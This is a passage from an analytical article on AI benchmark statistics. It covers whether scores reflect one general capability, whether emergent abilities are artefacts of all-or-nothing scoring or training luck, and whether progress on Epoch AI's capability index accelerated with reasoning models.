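| 3 | 50, 50 | 50, 70 | 70, 50 | 70, 70 |
| 4 | 70, 70 | 70, 90 | 90, 70 | 90, 90 |

Within any one year, a model's chess score does not predict its translation score. Across all 16 models, however, the correlation is 0.83 and the first component holds 92% of the variation. Adding more unrelated skills of the same kind would lower that share only slightly, to 87% with five skills and 85% with twelve. Shared timing alone could therefore produce figures like Krakauer's 90% and the 79% in *One Capability or Many?*.

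The same thing happens in people, whose memory, eyesight and health all tend to decline with age. *Examining age-related shared variance between face cognition, vision, and self-reported physical health* found that one factor could account for much of the variation these share. Controlling for age weakened the correlations among them but did not remove them.

Skills don't even have to rise at the same time to look like one underlying capability. *Spurious Factor Analysis* (Onatski and Wang, 2021) showed that when many unrelated quantities drift over time, a few components account for nearly all of their variation, and the usual tests wrongly suggest a few common factors. *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables* (Hamilton, Ma and Xi, 2022) avoids this problem by forecasting each series from its own past and then looking for common factors in the forecast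 errors. For AI, that would mean checking whether a release that scores above its forecast on one benchmark tends to do so on others.

### What remains after removing the trend

Researchers have tried a simpler correction. They fit a trend line to each benchmark's scores by release date, subtract it, and repeat the analysis on what is left. In the chess and translation example, this would cut the first component's share from 92% to 50%, the lowest possible with two benchmarks. The real data change much less:

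| Analysis | Trend removed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer, 19 models | Release date | Share of all variation | 90% | 77% |
| *One Capability or Many?*, 96 configurations | Release date | Share of common variation | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| *One Capability or Many?*, 89 models at one setting each | Release date | Share of common variation | 90.2% | 66.1% |
| Kearns, 4,395 models | Model size | Average correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |

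If Krakauer's five benchmarks had shared only a steady trend, the 77% would have been close to 20%. With only 19 models, chance could have raised it, but random data exceed 41% only one time in twenty. The shares in *One Capability or Many?* have a higher minimum because they compare three factors, each of which would have a one-third share if all were equal. The fall from 74.5% is also very uncertain. Still, one factor stood out from random data both before and after the adjustment. Shared timing in its simplest form is therefore not the whole explanation.

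Correcting for date by subtracting a straight-line trend can remove too much or too little. Newer models really are better, so the correction removes real progress along with any coincidence of timing. But it can't fully remove a curved trend, so if all the benchmarks speed up together, some of that shared movement will remain.

Release date is also an imperfect measure of the resources that go into a model. A big company's flagship and a tiny model for phones may come out in the same week, and the flagship will be better at nearly everything. If the models in the chess and translation example differed in budget as well as in luck, the two skills would correlate even among models released in the same year. Kearns found that the largest factor partly tracked the number of parameters, and concluded that this factor is best explained as a proxy for model size.

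Kearns's own results complicate this conclusion. When Kearns assumed an S-curve between capability and score, the dominant factor split into three, even without adjustment for size. The three factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14% of the common variation. In *One Capability or Many?*, a similar transformation instead raised the largest factor's share to 91.8%. The general factor's apparent dominance therefore depends partly on the assumed link function, as do distances on the ECI.

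### Signs of more than one skill

A dominant factor can still leave large differences in scores unexplained. If scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points and one component accounts for 79% of their variance, the remainder has a standard deviation of about 11 points. This remainder could be noise or come from other skills.

Krakauer argues that the general factor is weakening as companies specialise. On four benchmarks, its share of the variance was 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for those from April to September 2024, and 64% for later ones. The last group contained only four models, and with so few, the first component would hold about 60% on average even if the four benchmarks were completely unrelated, so the 64% is very weak evidence. The earlier fall may be partly because the second period is only half as long as the first, which gave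 models less time to improve together. A second component did not stand out from chance in any of the groups he could test.

Krakauer also found that once he removed the general factor, most of the remaining correlations were negative, and took this as a sign that models trade one skill for another. But some of this negative correlation is a mathematical result of removing the factor. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in it, so what remains of a model's scores must add up to roughly zero, and a model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on others. This alone makes the average correlation about −0.25, and Krakauer's was −0.24. It is more informative that MATH still correlated positively with GPQA Diamond, and GSM8K with HumanEval.

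Epoch AI found a second component that was only just distinguishable from chance. Models that rank high on it are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer through many steps, but bad at vision and at the hardest FrontierMath problems. The five highest were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". Claude Opus 4.5's low score on FrontierMath Tier 4 fits this pattern.

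By May 2026 this difference had partly disappeared. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models still did better at software engineering than expected from their overall ECI, but that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their overall level in mathematics. If the mathematics gap came from Anthropic's priorities, more work on mathematics could have closed it.

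A 2026 extension of the ECI, built outside Epoch AI, rates each model on four abilities instead of one: abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge, agentic work and the kind of question answering that older benchmarks test. Each benchmark weights the four differently, and strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The extension predicted scores left out of the fit much better than a single scale did. But only 6% of its table of models and benchmarks had scores, and repeated fits produced different sets of abilities without added assumptions, including that new models usually improve on older ones in the same family.

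The extension also includes people as test-takers, which makes a single scale harder to defend. Most people get nearly everything right on puzzles like ARC-AGI and do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models do the reverse. No single scale can rank both groups correctly on both tests. Chess, coding and science scores might rise together among AI models because companies build them in similar ways, rather than because the tasks require the same ability.

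*One Capability or Many?* examined the narrower question of whether four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid work such as handling banking requests, measure something distinct. In one test, the four did not form a factor of their own after adjustment for release date. Even before that adjustment, the second component accounted for only 0.91 benchmarks' worth of variation, below the 1.57 needed to distinguish it from random data.

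The other test hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either their average or three separate factors. The average accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden economic scores, and the three factors for 81%. That gain was small but statistically clear with the linear methods, which predicted best. With methods based on decision trees, the average did better than the three factors.

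The tests disagree because one detects a separate factor only if it is large enough to stand out from chance patterns among 96 configurations, while the other can detect small but consistent improvements in prediction. The three factors also improved predictions for most of the eight other benchmarks, so the extra information was not specific to economic work. The result also doesn't show that the four economic benchmarks add information the other eight lack, because whenever one was hidden, the other three stayed in the data. A single number evidently captures most of the differences between models but misses some small, real ones.

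### A summary or a cause?

Even if there were only one factor, it would not have to be an ability that models have. Krakauer distinguishes a general factor that is a statistical regularity from one that is a cause, meaning a single capacity that makes a model good at many things. Correlations between scores can establish the regularity, but very different causes could produce the same correlations.

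*g, a Statistical Myth* uses cars as an example. Among ten measurements of different car models, the leading factor is roughly size. Larger cars tend to have more powerful engines, more seats and higher prices, and they use more fuel. Size is a useful summary of these features, but it isn't something inside the car that produces both the seats and the engine, which vary together because designers tend to choose them together.

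The essay also describes an argument Godfrey Thomson made in 1914. Suppose there are a thousand independent abilities, and each test draws on a random 800. Any two tests then share about 640 abilities, 80% of what each requires, so their scores correlate at about 0.8. One factor dominates the scores even though no ability matters more than any other. For AI benchmarks, the abilities might include following instructions, doing arithmetic and keeping track of a long text. *Structure and Correlates of Cognitive Aging in a Narrow Age Cohort* takes a similar view of people. It found one broad dimension behind much of the change in mental abilities with age, but holds that cognitive ageing has many causes.

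Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce about the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so a company that raises it makes its model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but customers want models that can do many things, so companies do all of that work at once.

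Both worlds have precedents. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, while early language models, trained only to predict the next word, beat specialised systems at many language tasks. Epoch AI takes Claude's uneven profile as weak evidence for the contingent world, and sees stronger evidence in the large sums companies spend on specialised training data. That spending isn't decisive, because training on one kind of task might also help with others.

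Testing whether benchmark scores share a single cause would require changing one thing and seeing what else changes. If training a model only on accounting also improved its chess and chemistry by as much as their correlations suggest, a shared cause would be much more plausible. Kearns makes no causal claim from the leaderboard data and suggests intervening on the parts of a neural network linked to particular capabilities. Epoch AI proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether scores on it still follow general capability. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual.

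### What the smooth line adds

A composite can be smooth even when there is no general ability behind it. In the chess and translation example there is none, yet the average of the two scores rises by exactly 20 points a year and one component dominates.

One general ability wouldn't guarantee a smooth composite either, because a sudden leap in that ability would raise scores on all the benchmarks together, and the composite would jump too. The general factor would then look stronger than before, because the gap between older and newer models would widen on every benchmark. Smoothness depends entirely on the order in which models came out, which factor analysis doesn't use, so evidence of a general factor is not evidence of smoothness, or vice versa.

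A smooth composite rules out most large jumps shared across benchmarks, so the shared part of progress must have been fairly steady. It could come from one steadily growing ability, or from companies working on many skills at once, perhaps with steady growth in spending and computing power. So far, both explanations fit the trend line equally well.

If companies stopped trying to improve every skill, a single underlying ability would keep the neglected skills improving along with the rest. If the skills are separate, the neglected ones would stall, but the composite could still rise smoothly because the others were improving.

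## Are steep rises on single benchmarks real jumps in skill?

A composite index can rise smoothly even when scores on individual benchmarks jump. Such a jump may mean that models suddenly acquired a skill, or all-or-nothing scoring may have made gradual progress look sudden. Chance differences between training runs can also produce a jump, especially on a chart with only a few models. Researchers have debated these explanations since 2022, mostly by comparing language models of different sizes.

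### Abilities that appear at a certain size

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it. Performance stays near random guessing up to some model size, then climbs well above chance. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), cites a list of 137 such abilities.

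Wei and colleagues stress that these leaps are hard to predict. GPT-3 failed a test of word meaning called Word in Context even at its full size of 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that its architecture was the cause. PaLM, a later Google model without the architectural changes they had suggested, did better than guessing at 540 billion parameters. Factors other than size also matter. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, a 62-billion-parameter PaLM did better than guessing while two larger models, GPT-3 and a 137-billion-parameter LaMDA, did not, possibly because PaLM had better training data.

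### What all-or-nothing scoring does

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these leaps come from the scoring. Suppose that a task has L steps and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. If only a perfect answer counts, then

share of tasks solved = p^L

For a task with 20 steps, this gives:

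| Accuracy per step | Average steps right, out of 20 | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 1% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 97% | 19.4 | 54% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

If a task has 20 steps and every step must be correct, raising accuracy per step from 90% to 99% raises the share of tasks solved from 12% to 82%. With partial credit for each correct step, the score would rise by only 9 percentage points. The 12% and 82% figures assume that errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors in real answers aren't, but GPT-3's accuracy at arithmetic still fell roughly as this assumption predicts when the answers got longer.

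They tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Arithmetic ability seemed to appear suddenly in the larger models when only exact answers counted. But when they counted the errors in the same answers instead, performance improved steadily with model size.

They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model got exact answers more often than chance. A short test can easily miss such a low success rate. On a benchmark with 41 problems, like FrontierMath Tier 4, a model with a 1% chance of solving each problem would score zero about two-thirds of the time.

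More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-bench appeared under two scoring rules. One was exact match, and the other gave full marks if the model assigned the highest probability to the correct option and nothing otherwise. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which uses the squared error in the model's probabilities, the jumps disappeared. They also produced jumps deliberately. As they enlarged networks that compress and rebuild images, the average error fell smoothly, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff rose abruptly.

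Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that the mirage exists only because of "the programmers' choice of metric". He and his colleagues make a weaker claim in their paper. They conclude that some reported abilities appear to be mirages, but leave open whether language models have other abilities that really are emergent.

All-or-nothing scoring also has a limited effect on how steep a benchmark looks when scores are plotted against capability. Suppose that accuracy on a single step follows a logistic curve with ARC-AGI's slope, rising from 20% to 80% over 13 ECI points. The share of 20-step tasks solved then rises from 20% to 80% over 9.6 points, and adding more steps could never reduce this below 9.4. If single-step accuracy instead rises as gradually as WeirdML's curve, the same increase takes at least about 25 points however many steps there are, so scoring alone can't turn a curve like WeirdML's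 into one like ARC-AGI-3's.

The scoring mainly delays the rise. In the 20-step example, the score reaches 20% only when accuracy per step is 92%. With many steps, the curve approaches the lopsided Gompertz shape that Krakauer tried, which rises quickly from the floor and levels off slowly near the ceiling. The three OTIS Mock AIME scores from the ECI data weakly suggested the same shape, and that test does require exact answers.

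### A jump in usefulness

A sudden rise in completed tasks can matter a great deal even if the steps improve gradually. In the example, someone relying on the model would go from redoing seven tasks in eight to fewer than one in five. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, points out that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591 but still wrong, and any partial credit for it would be arbitrary.

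Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump increases gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, require a chain of steps in which one mistake can ruin the result. Often nobody knows how to divide such a task into steps until someone has solved it, so the smooth underlying improvement may not help much in predicting the sharp rise in success.

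Wei and colleagues had raised the scoring problem themselves in 2022. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that cross-entropy loss (the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives the correct text) improved as models grew, even while ordinary scores stayed near the level of guessing. But they couldn't use the loss to predict when those scores would rise. In a later reply, Wei adds that some jumps remain under a different measure. On a task of transliterating from the phonetic alphabet, the loss curve bends sharply at a certain model size, and several partial-credit scores on other tasks rise at the same model size as the strict scores.

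*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested whether the choice of measure explains such leaps by evaluating models on MMLU and a similar exam, C-Eval, at many points during training. Accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score all began to improve only after the models' loss on their general training text fell below a threshold. The choice of measure therefore does not fully explain the leap on MMLU. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of neural networks, likewise concludes that the choice of measure explains only some reported leaps.

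### Learning in discrete pieces

Leaps would remain under a different scoring method if models learned skills in pieces that they either have or lack. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) call these pieces quanta in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. A quantum might be a fact, an algorithm or another basic skill. The paper shows how a model's average loss could fall smoothly even if it learned this way.

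Their theory assumes that a network learns the most frequently useful pieces first, and that the usefulness of later pieces falls off as a power law. The kth piece helps with this share of all predictions:

p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

Here α is a positive number that sets how quickly the shares shrink. It isn't the benchmark slope, which has the same symbol. Dividing by ζ(α+1), the sum of k^−(α+1) over all k, makes the shares add up to 1.

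Suppose that each prediction depends on one piece, and that learning a piece lowers the loss on its predictions from b to a. A model that has learned the first n pieces then has an average loss of

L_n = a + (b − a)(p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + …)

For large n, the sum is close to an integral, and the integral of k^−(α+1) from n to infinity is n^−α/α. Therefore

L_n ≈ a + (b − a) n^−α / (α ζ(α+1))

The avoidable loss, L_n − a, is a smooth power law in n even though the model learns each piece in one jump. If each piece takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the model's size, so the avoidable loss is also a power law in size.

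When α is 0.4, about 31% of the original avoidable loss remains after 10 pieces, 13% after 100 and 5% after 1,000. Each new piece removes roughly α/n of the remaining avoidable loss, so the eleventh removes almost 4% but the hundred-and-first only 0.4%, which would be hard to see on a chart. This is the same smoothing as in an average of benchmarks, except that the pieces have very unequal weights.

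The theory also covers training data. If a network needs a minimum number of examples to learn a piece, it learns rarer pieces only as the dataset grows, and the avoidable loss falls in proportion to D^(−α/(α+1)), where D is the number of examples. For α = 0.4, ten times as much data cuts the avoidable loss by about half, while ten times as many parameters would cut it by 60%.

Michaud and colleagues first tried this on 500 artificial puzzles. In each puzzle, a small network had to work out whether three particular bits in a string of 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. Extra bits identified the puzzle, and some puzzles came up far more often than others, following the power law with α = 0.4. The loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped, but the drops came at different times, so the total loss fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can work, although the researchers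 had built the required structure into the data.

The results on real language were less clear. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters on about 10 million tokens (words or parts of words). For some tokens, the loss dropped sharply at one model size, but for most it improved at several. The theory can explain this if most predictions depend on several pieces, though the researchers concede that gradual learning might be a simpler explanation. They also had only one model of each size, so the sharp drops could be noise.

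They then looked for the pieces directly by grouping 10,000 tokens that the smallest model seemed to predict in similar ways internally. If the theory is right, group size should fall with rank as a power law with an exponent of about −1.08. They measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This agreement is weak support for the theory, because they could get similar-looking curves from a very noisy artificial example.

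*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) takes the power law that Michaud and colleagues had assumed and derives it from the structure of the data. But it suggests that networks learn the pieces gradually and in parallel rather than one at a time, in which case the pieces could be real without producing sharp jumps.

If skills do come in pieces, scores on a benchmark should rise abruptly when its tasks need one piece, or several that models learn at about the same time. Scores should rise gradually when the tasks need pieces that models learn at very different times. BIG-bench's measures of breakthroughs and linearity distinguish these two patterns. Michaud and colleagues suggest that one could forecast when models will learn a skill by estimating how often it helps to predict the training text. Companies now also train models directly on mathematics and programming tasks,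 which probably makes such forecasts harder for outsiders, who don't know how much practice the models get.

Even a sudden drop in loss doesn't prove that learning was sudden. Windows on Theory describes experiments on parity puzzles in which the error stayed high and then fell abruptly, although the network's weights on the relevant bits had been growing more gradually. But *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in continuous measurements of a network's internals. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, it is an open question which leaps in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

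### Luck in training

Training usually starts from random parameter values and presents the examples in random order, so two runs with the same design and data can turn out differently. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained 200 small networks of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

At many sizes, the runs split into a group that had learned the general method and handled the longer numbers well, and a group that hadn't learned it and failed. As the networks got larger, the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success, but the proportion of successful runs mostly rose gradually. The split remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token in the answer.

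Suppose a model's chance of success is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four successive sizes. Researchers who train one model of each size have a 54% chance of seeing a single leap from failure to success, even though the underlying probability rises by only 20 percentage points at each step. They have a 39% chance of seeing a larger model fail after a smaller one has succeeded. Training many models of each size would reveal the steady rise.

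Size also had a more abrupt effect. Highly successful runs first appeared when the networks reached three layers, or two attention heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. The typical run succeeded only at a larger size, so an estimate of the minimum from a single series of models could be much too high.

Larger networks don't always produce more uniform results. In another experiment, networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules, only one of which is right for English. Networks with three layers mostly scored around 70% on sentences for which the two rules give different answers. With six layers, most runs scored 100%, but some learned the wrong rule and scored zero.

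To test language models without training hundreds from scratch, Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, and replaced some of its final parameters with random values. They trained 80 copies on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near zero on MMLU. At 10%, some scored near zero while others scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. Above 20%, all the copies scored at about that level or better. A larger version, with 1.5 billion parameters, reached that level consistently with only 10%.

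The copies near zero were failing to give valid multiple-choice answers, so the experiment shows more about learning a format than about acquiring knowledge. The models were also much smaller than those that set benchmark records. Loss on ordinary text showed no such split, which suggests that luck affects some skills far more than general performance.

Luck alone is a poor explanation for a steep rise that many later models repeat. On FrontierMath Tier 4, four models released by two companies between April and July 2026 all scored above 70%. If success were mostly due to chance, some of them should have scored lower. This argument is limited because companies choose which models to release and often build one on another.

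### Too few models on the chart

A family of models often comes in only three to five sizes, too few to distinguish a leap from a gradual rise. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, filled in the gaps with about 100 public models from many families. Because some families perform better than others with the same computing power, they compared models by general capability, calculated from standard benchmarks.

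Several supposedly emergent abilities followed smooth S-curves, which Ruan and colleagues could predict using only models weaker than Llama-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Wei had argued that the flat part of a curve wouldn't show when the rise would begin, even with results from many more model sizes. In this case, other benchmarks provided that information because they already distinguished between models that all scored near the floor on the harder task.

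A smooth S-curve can still be very steep, so the result is evidence against sudden steps but not against fast rises. Ruan and colleagues assumed a logistic link in their predictions, and they found the pattern for only some of the disputed abilities. Combining models from many developers probably averages out some of the luck in separate training runs, which makes the general trend clearer but can't rule out a sudden change within one run.

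### Learning the kind of question

A model can also fail a test because it can't yet handle that kind of question. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 56 models trained before and after November 2023. From about that time, developers increasingly described training practices that prepare models for the kinds of tasks in benchmarks. This differs from cheating by training on the test's own questions.

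With the same amount of computing power, the newer models scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then gave all the models the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterwards, the difference was half a point on each benchmark, too small to distinguish from zero. The older models had improved much more, and many went from chance-level scores to well above chance.

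As models got more of this practice, their scores rose above guessing at smaller sizes, and the leap gradually turned into a steady improvement with computing power. The same happened on MMLU, where changing the scoring hadn't removed the threshold. Until a model can choose from a list of options, it may give each of them about the same probability even if it has the relevant knowledge, and continuous scores would then stay flat too.

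A further test changed the format but kept the same questions and models. It used ARC Challenge, a set of grade-school questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The newer models had no clear lead when the researchers checked which answer each model rated the most likely continuation, but they led by about as much as on MMLU when the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one. Only the format can explain this difference. The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because models may learn mathematics, as well as the form of the test, from 600,000 mathematics problems.

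*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked how well models recalled facts in different formats during training. Models became competent at completing sentences with the facts after 70,000 training steps, at open questions after 85,000 and at multiple-choice questions after 99,000. Multiple-choice questions with a negation took 868,000 steps. Facts also didn't carry over reliably from one format to another. Scores on a test in the hardest format would therefore have stayed near the floor long after the models could recall many of the facts.

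Learning a test's format is a real gain, but a narrower one than the test's subject suggests. If many benchmarks in a composite use the same format, a model that learns it would score higher on all of them, which would look like a broad jump in knowledge or reasoning.

### What results on single questions could show

A benchmark's total score hides much of the evidence needed to choose between these explanations. Evaluators could learn more by having successive models attempt each question many times, giving credit for correct steps, and comparing the results with those from separately trained copies:

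| Explanation | Success rate on one question | Credit for correct steps | Separately trained copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing scoring | Rises from a very low level through intermediate values | Rises well before the total score | Give similar results |
| Skill learned as one piece | Goes from almost never to almost always, along with related questions | Jumps for the steps that need the skill | Usually jump at a similar size |
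| Luck in training | Is high in some copies and low in others | May split in the same way | Split into successes and failures |
| Unfamiliar format | Rises after brief practice on different questions of the same kind | May stay low until the model learns the format | All improve after the same practice |

Repeated attempts are especially useful when scores are near zero. In the 20-step example, a model that gets 80% of steps right has only a 1.2% chance of solving the task in a single attempt, but a 69% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. A model that lacked an essential skill would keep failing, unless it guessed the answer or found a way to solve the task without that skill.

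Results on individual questions would also identify benchmarks whose scores rise steeply only because their questions are about equally hard. The success rate on each question could then rise gradually, but most would rise at the same time. If models instead go abruptly from failing to solving different questions at different times, the benchmark's total score will hide those jumps, as a composite index can.

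*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a leap still appears when the scoring, the subset of questions or the prompt wording changes, and then looking for a matching change inside the model. Outsiders can do the first three checks on a current benchmark if they have access to the models and the questions. Training many copies of a frontier model would cost far too much, but developers could test versions saved during a single run. This would show whether success on a question came suddenly or built up over weeks of training.

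## How large must a jump be to show in a composite, and have any shown?

A jump shows in a composite only if it is larger than the scatter of models around the trend. That scatter is small on the ECI. Thirteen reasoning models set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026, and in Epoch AI's fit to data from 1 September 2026 they typically lie about 1.2 points from a straight line. GPT-5 Pro is furthest from the line, at 2.2 points below.

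If scatter around the trend line were the only source of uncertainty, a new record model 2.5 points from the line would be unusual. At 14 points a year, that is two months of progress. Epoch AI's 90% band for the next record is wider because it also allows for uncertainty in the index itself. For a model released on 9 June 2026, the band runs from 3 points below the line to 5 points above. A single release therefore has to be about four months ahead of the trend before chance becomes a poor explanation.

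A jump in a single skill can hardly reach that size. If ten equally informative benchmarks determine a model's ECI, the capability implied by one of them must rise by 50 points to raise the index by five. Even going from 1% to 99% on a test as steep as ARC-AGI raises the implied capability by only 44 points.

### Detecting a change of pace

Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how soon a fitted index would show that progress had sped up. The capability of their simulated models grew at a constant rate until a chosen date and faster after it, while new benchmarks got harder at a steady rate. They generated scores from these trends, fitted the index to the scores alone, and then fitted a line with one bend to the leading models. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope more than doubled at the bend.

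With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months if all the models sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, and raising it from half the usual level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. The method was 27% faster when every model sped up than when only a quarter of them did. Oddly, a fourfold acceleration was only slightly quicker to detect than a doubling.

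When the pace of progress had not changed, the method still gave a false alarm of acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If there is a 10% chance that the pace of progress has doubled, and a real doubling always sets off the alarm, then an alarm raises that chance to only 23%. Ho and colleagues call the method ad hoc and recommend treating an alarm as a reason to look for other evidence.

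None of their simulations included a one-off step. If the pace doubles from 14 points a year, new models will be 3.5 points above the old trend after three months. A one-off step of 3.5 points creates the same gap immediately, so it should be at least as easy to notice.

It is harder to tell a step from a change of pace. After a doubling the gap keeps growing, whereas after a step it stays the same, and only later models can reveal which is happening. Suppose capability jumps by 5 points and then carries on at 14 points a year. Someone who measures the average pace from just before the jump will get these results:

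| Time since the jump | Apparent pace (points a year) | Ratio to the true pace |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 34 | 2.4 |
| 6 months | 24 | 1.7 |
| 1 year | 19 | 1.4 |
| 2 years | 16.5 | 1.2 |

An alarm triggered by a doubling would stay on for the first four months and then turn off, although the models would still be 5 points ahead of the old trend.

### The speed-up of 2024

In the real data, Ho and colleagues found a bend in April 2024. The slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, or from roughly 8 to 16 points a year on the ECI's scale. That ratio, 1.95, is just short of their threshold.

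Epoch AI later ran a similar analysis on data up to December 2025, with 17 record-setting models. It estimated that the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year on 8 April 2024. A bent line fit better than a straight one by 5.2 on the AIC, and fit better in 90% of resampled datasets. The size of the change is much less certain, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the two slopes. The two analyses share most of their data, so their agreement adds little evidence.

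If reasoning models caused the bend, its estimated date of April 2024 is too early, because the first of them came out that September. Even the latest date in Epoch AI's interval, which runs from March 2023 to August 2024, is before then. A step could explain the discrepancy. When Epoch AI fits separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, the line for reasoning models starts 4.7 points above the other in September 2024. Extended backwards, it meets the other line in early February 2024. A method that allows a bend but no step has to join the two lines, so it will tend to date the bend months too early.

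The record itself jumped that autumn. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had held it since June with a score of 130.0. OpenAI's o1-mini raised it to 136.6 in September, and o1 raised it to 142.7 in December. These are the two largest rises between successive records from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. In the 15 months before Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the record, it had risen by less than 4 points. The 90% interval for o1-mini is 133.0 to 138.0, so its rise could have been as small as 3 points or as large as 8.

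Several companies made a similar jump when they moved to reasoning models. The scores below come from Epoch AI's September 2026 fit:

| Company | Earlier model | ECI | Reasoning model | ECI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 129.1 | o1-mini (September 2024) | 136.6 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 139.7 | 6.6 |
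| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 134.3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 141.8 | 7.5 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024) | 135.2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (January 2025) | 136.2 | 1.0 |

The DeepSeek pair is the most informative because R1 came out less than four weeks after V3 and used the same pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Most of the 6.6 points must therefore come from what DeepSeek did after pretraining. Google's gain was much smaller, so switching to reasoning did not guarantee a large jump.

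Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for the same pattern in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index built from WeirdML. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for each measure and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a fixed date.

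Two separate lines fit the data best on every measure except WeirdML, with a one-off jump for reasoning models followed by a trend two to three times as fast. However, several smoothly accelerating curves fit nearly as well on each measure, so the jump is a good description of the data but not an established fact. The label "reasoning" also covers several changes that came within a few months of each other. Companies used more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces what works, and they let models use more computing power for each answer.

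A single straight line fitted the WeirdML scores best. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML task and no outside tools, a setting that companies have not concentrated on in training. But the WeirdML data covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, which makes a bend hard to detect. The other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest because a computer can check the answers. The speed-up could be smaller in other kinds of work.

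There is also evidence that the pace picked up before reasoning models existed. Among non-reasoning models, the record rose by 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11.1 points over the following year, to GPT-4.5. GPT-4's score is uncertain, with an interval of 120.8 to 130.1, and a score near the bottom of that interval would remove about half the difference between the two rises. Faster growth from early 2024 is compatible with a jump that autumn, and the data look most like a mixture of both.

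### Did the benchmarks cause the bend?

The bend could instead come from the newer benchmarks, which are about 1.5 times as steep as older ones and often test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Adding them could have shifted the index towards tasks that reasoning models are good at, making steady progress look like a speed-up.

METR's time horizon could have the same fault. Its task set combines very short software actions with longer tasks, and the leading models moved from the first group to the second at about the time of the bend. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, the trend would turn upwards at that point even if the models kept improving at the same rate. WeirdML showed no bend, and it is a single benchmark with a gentle slope, so it has no such join between task groups.

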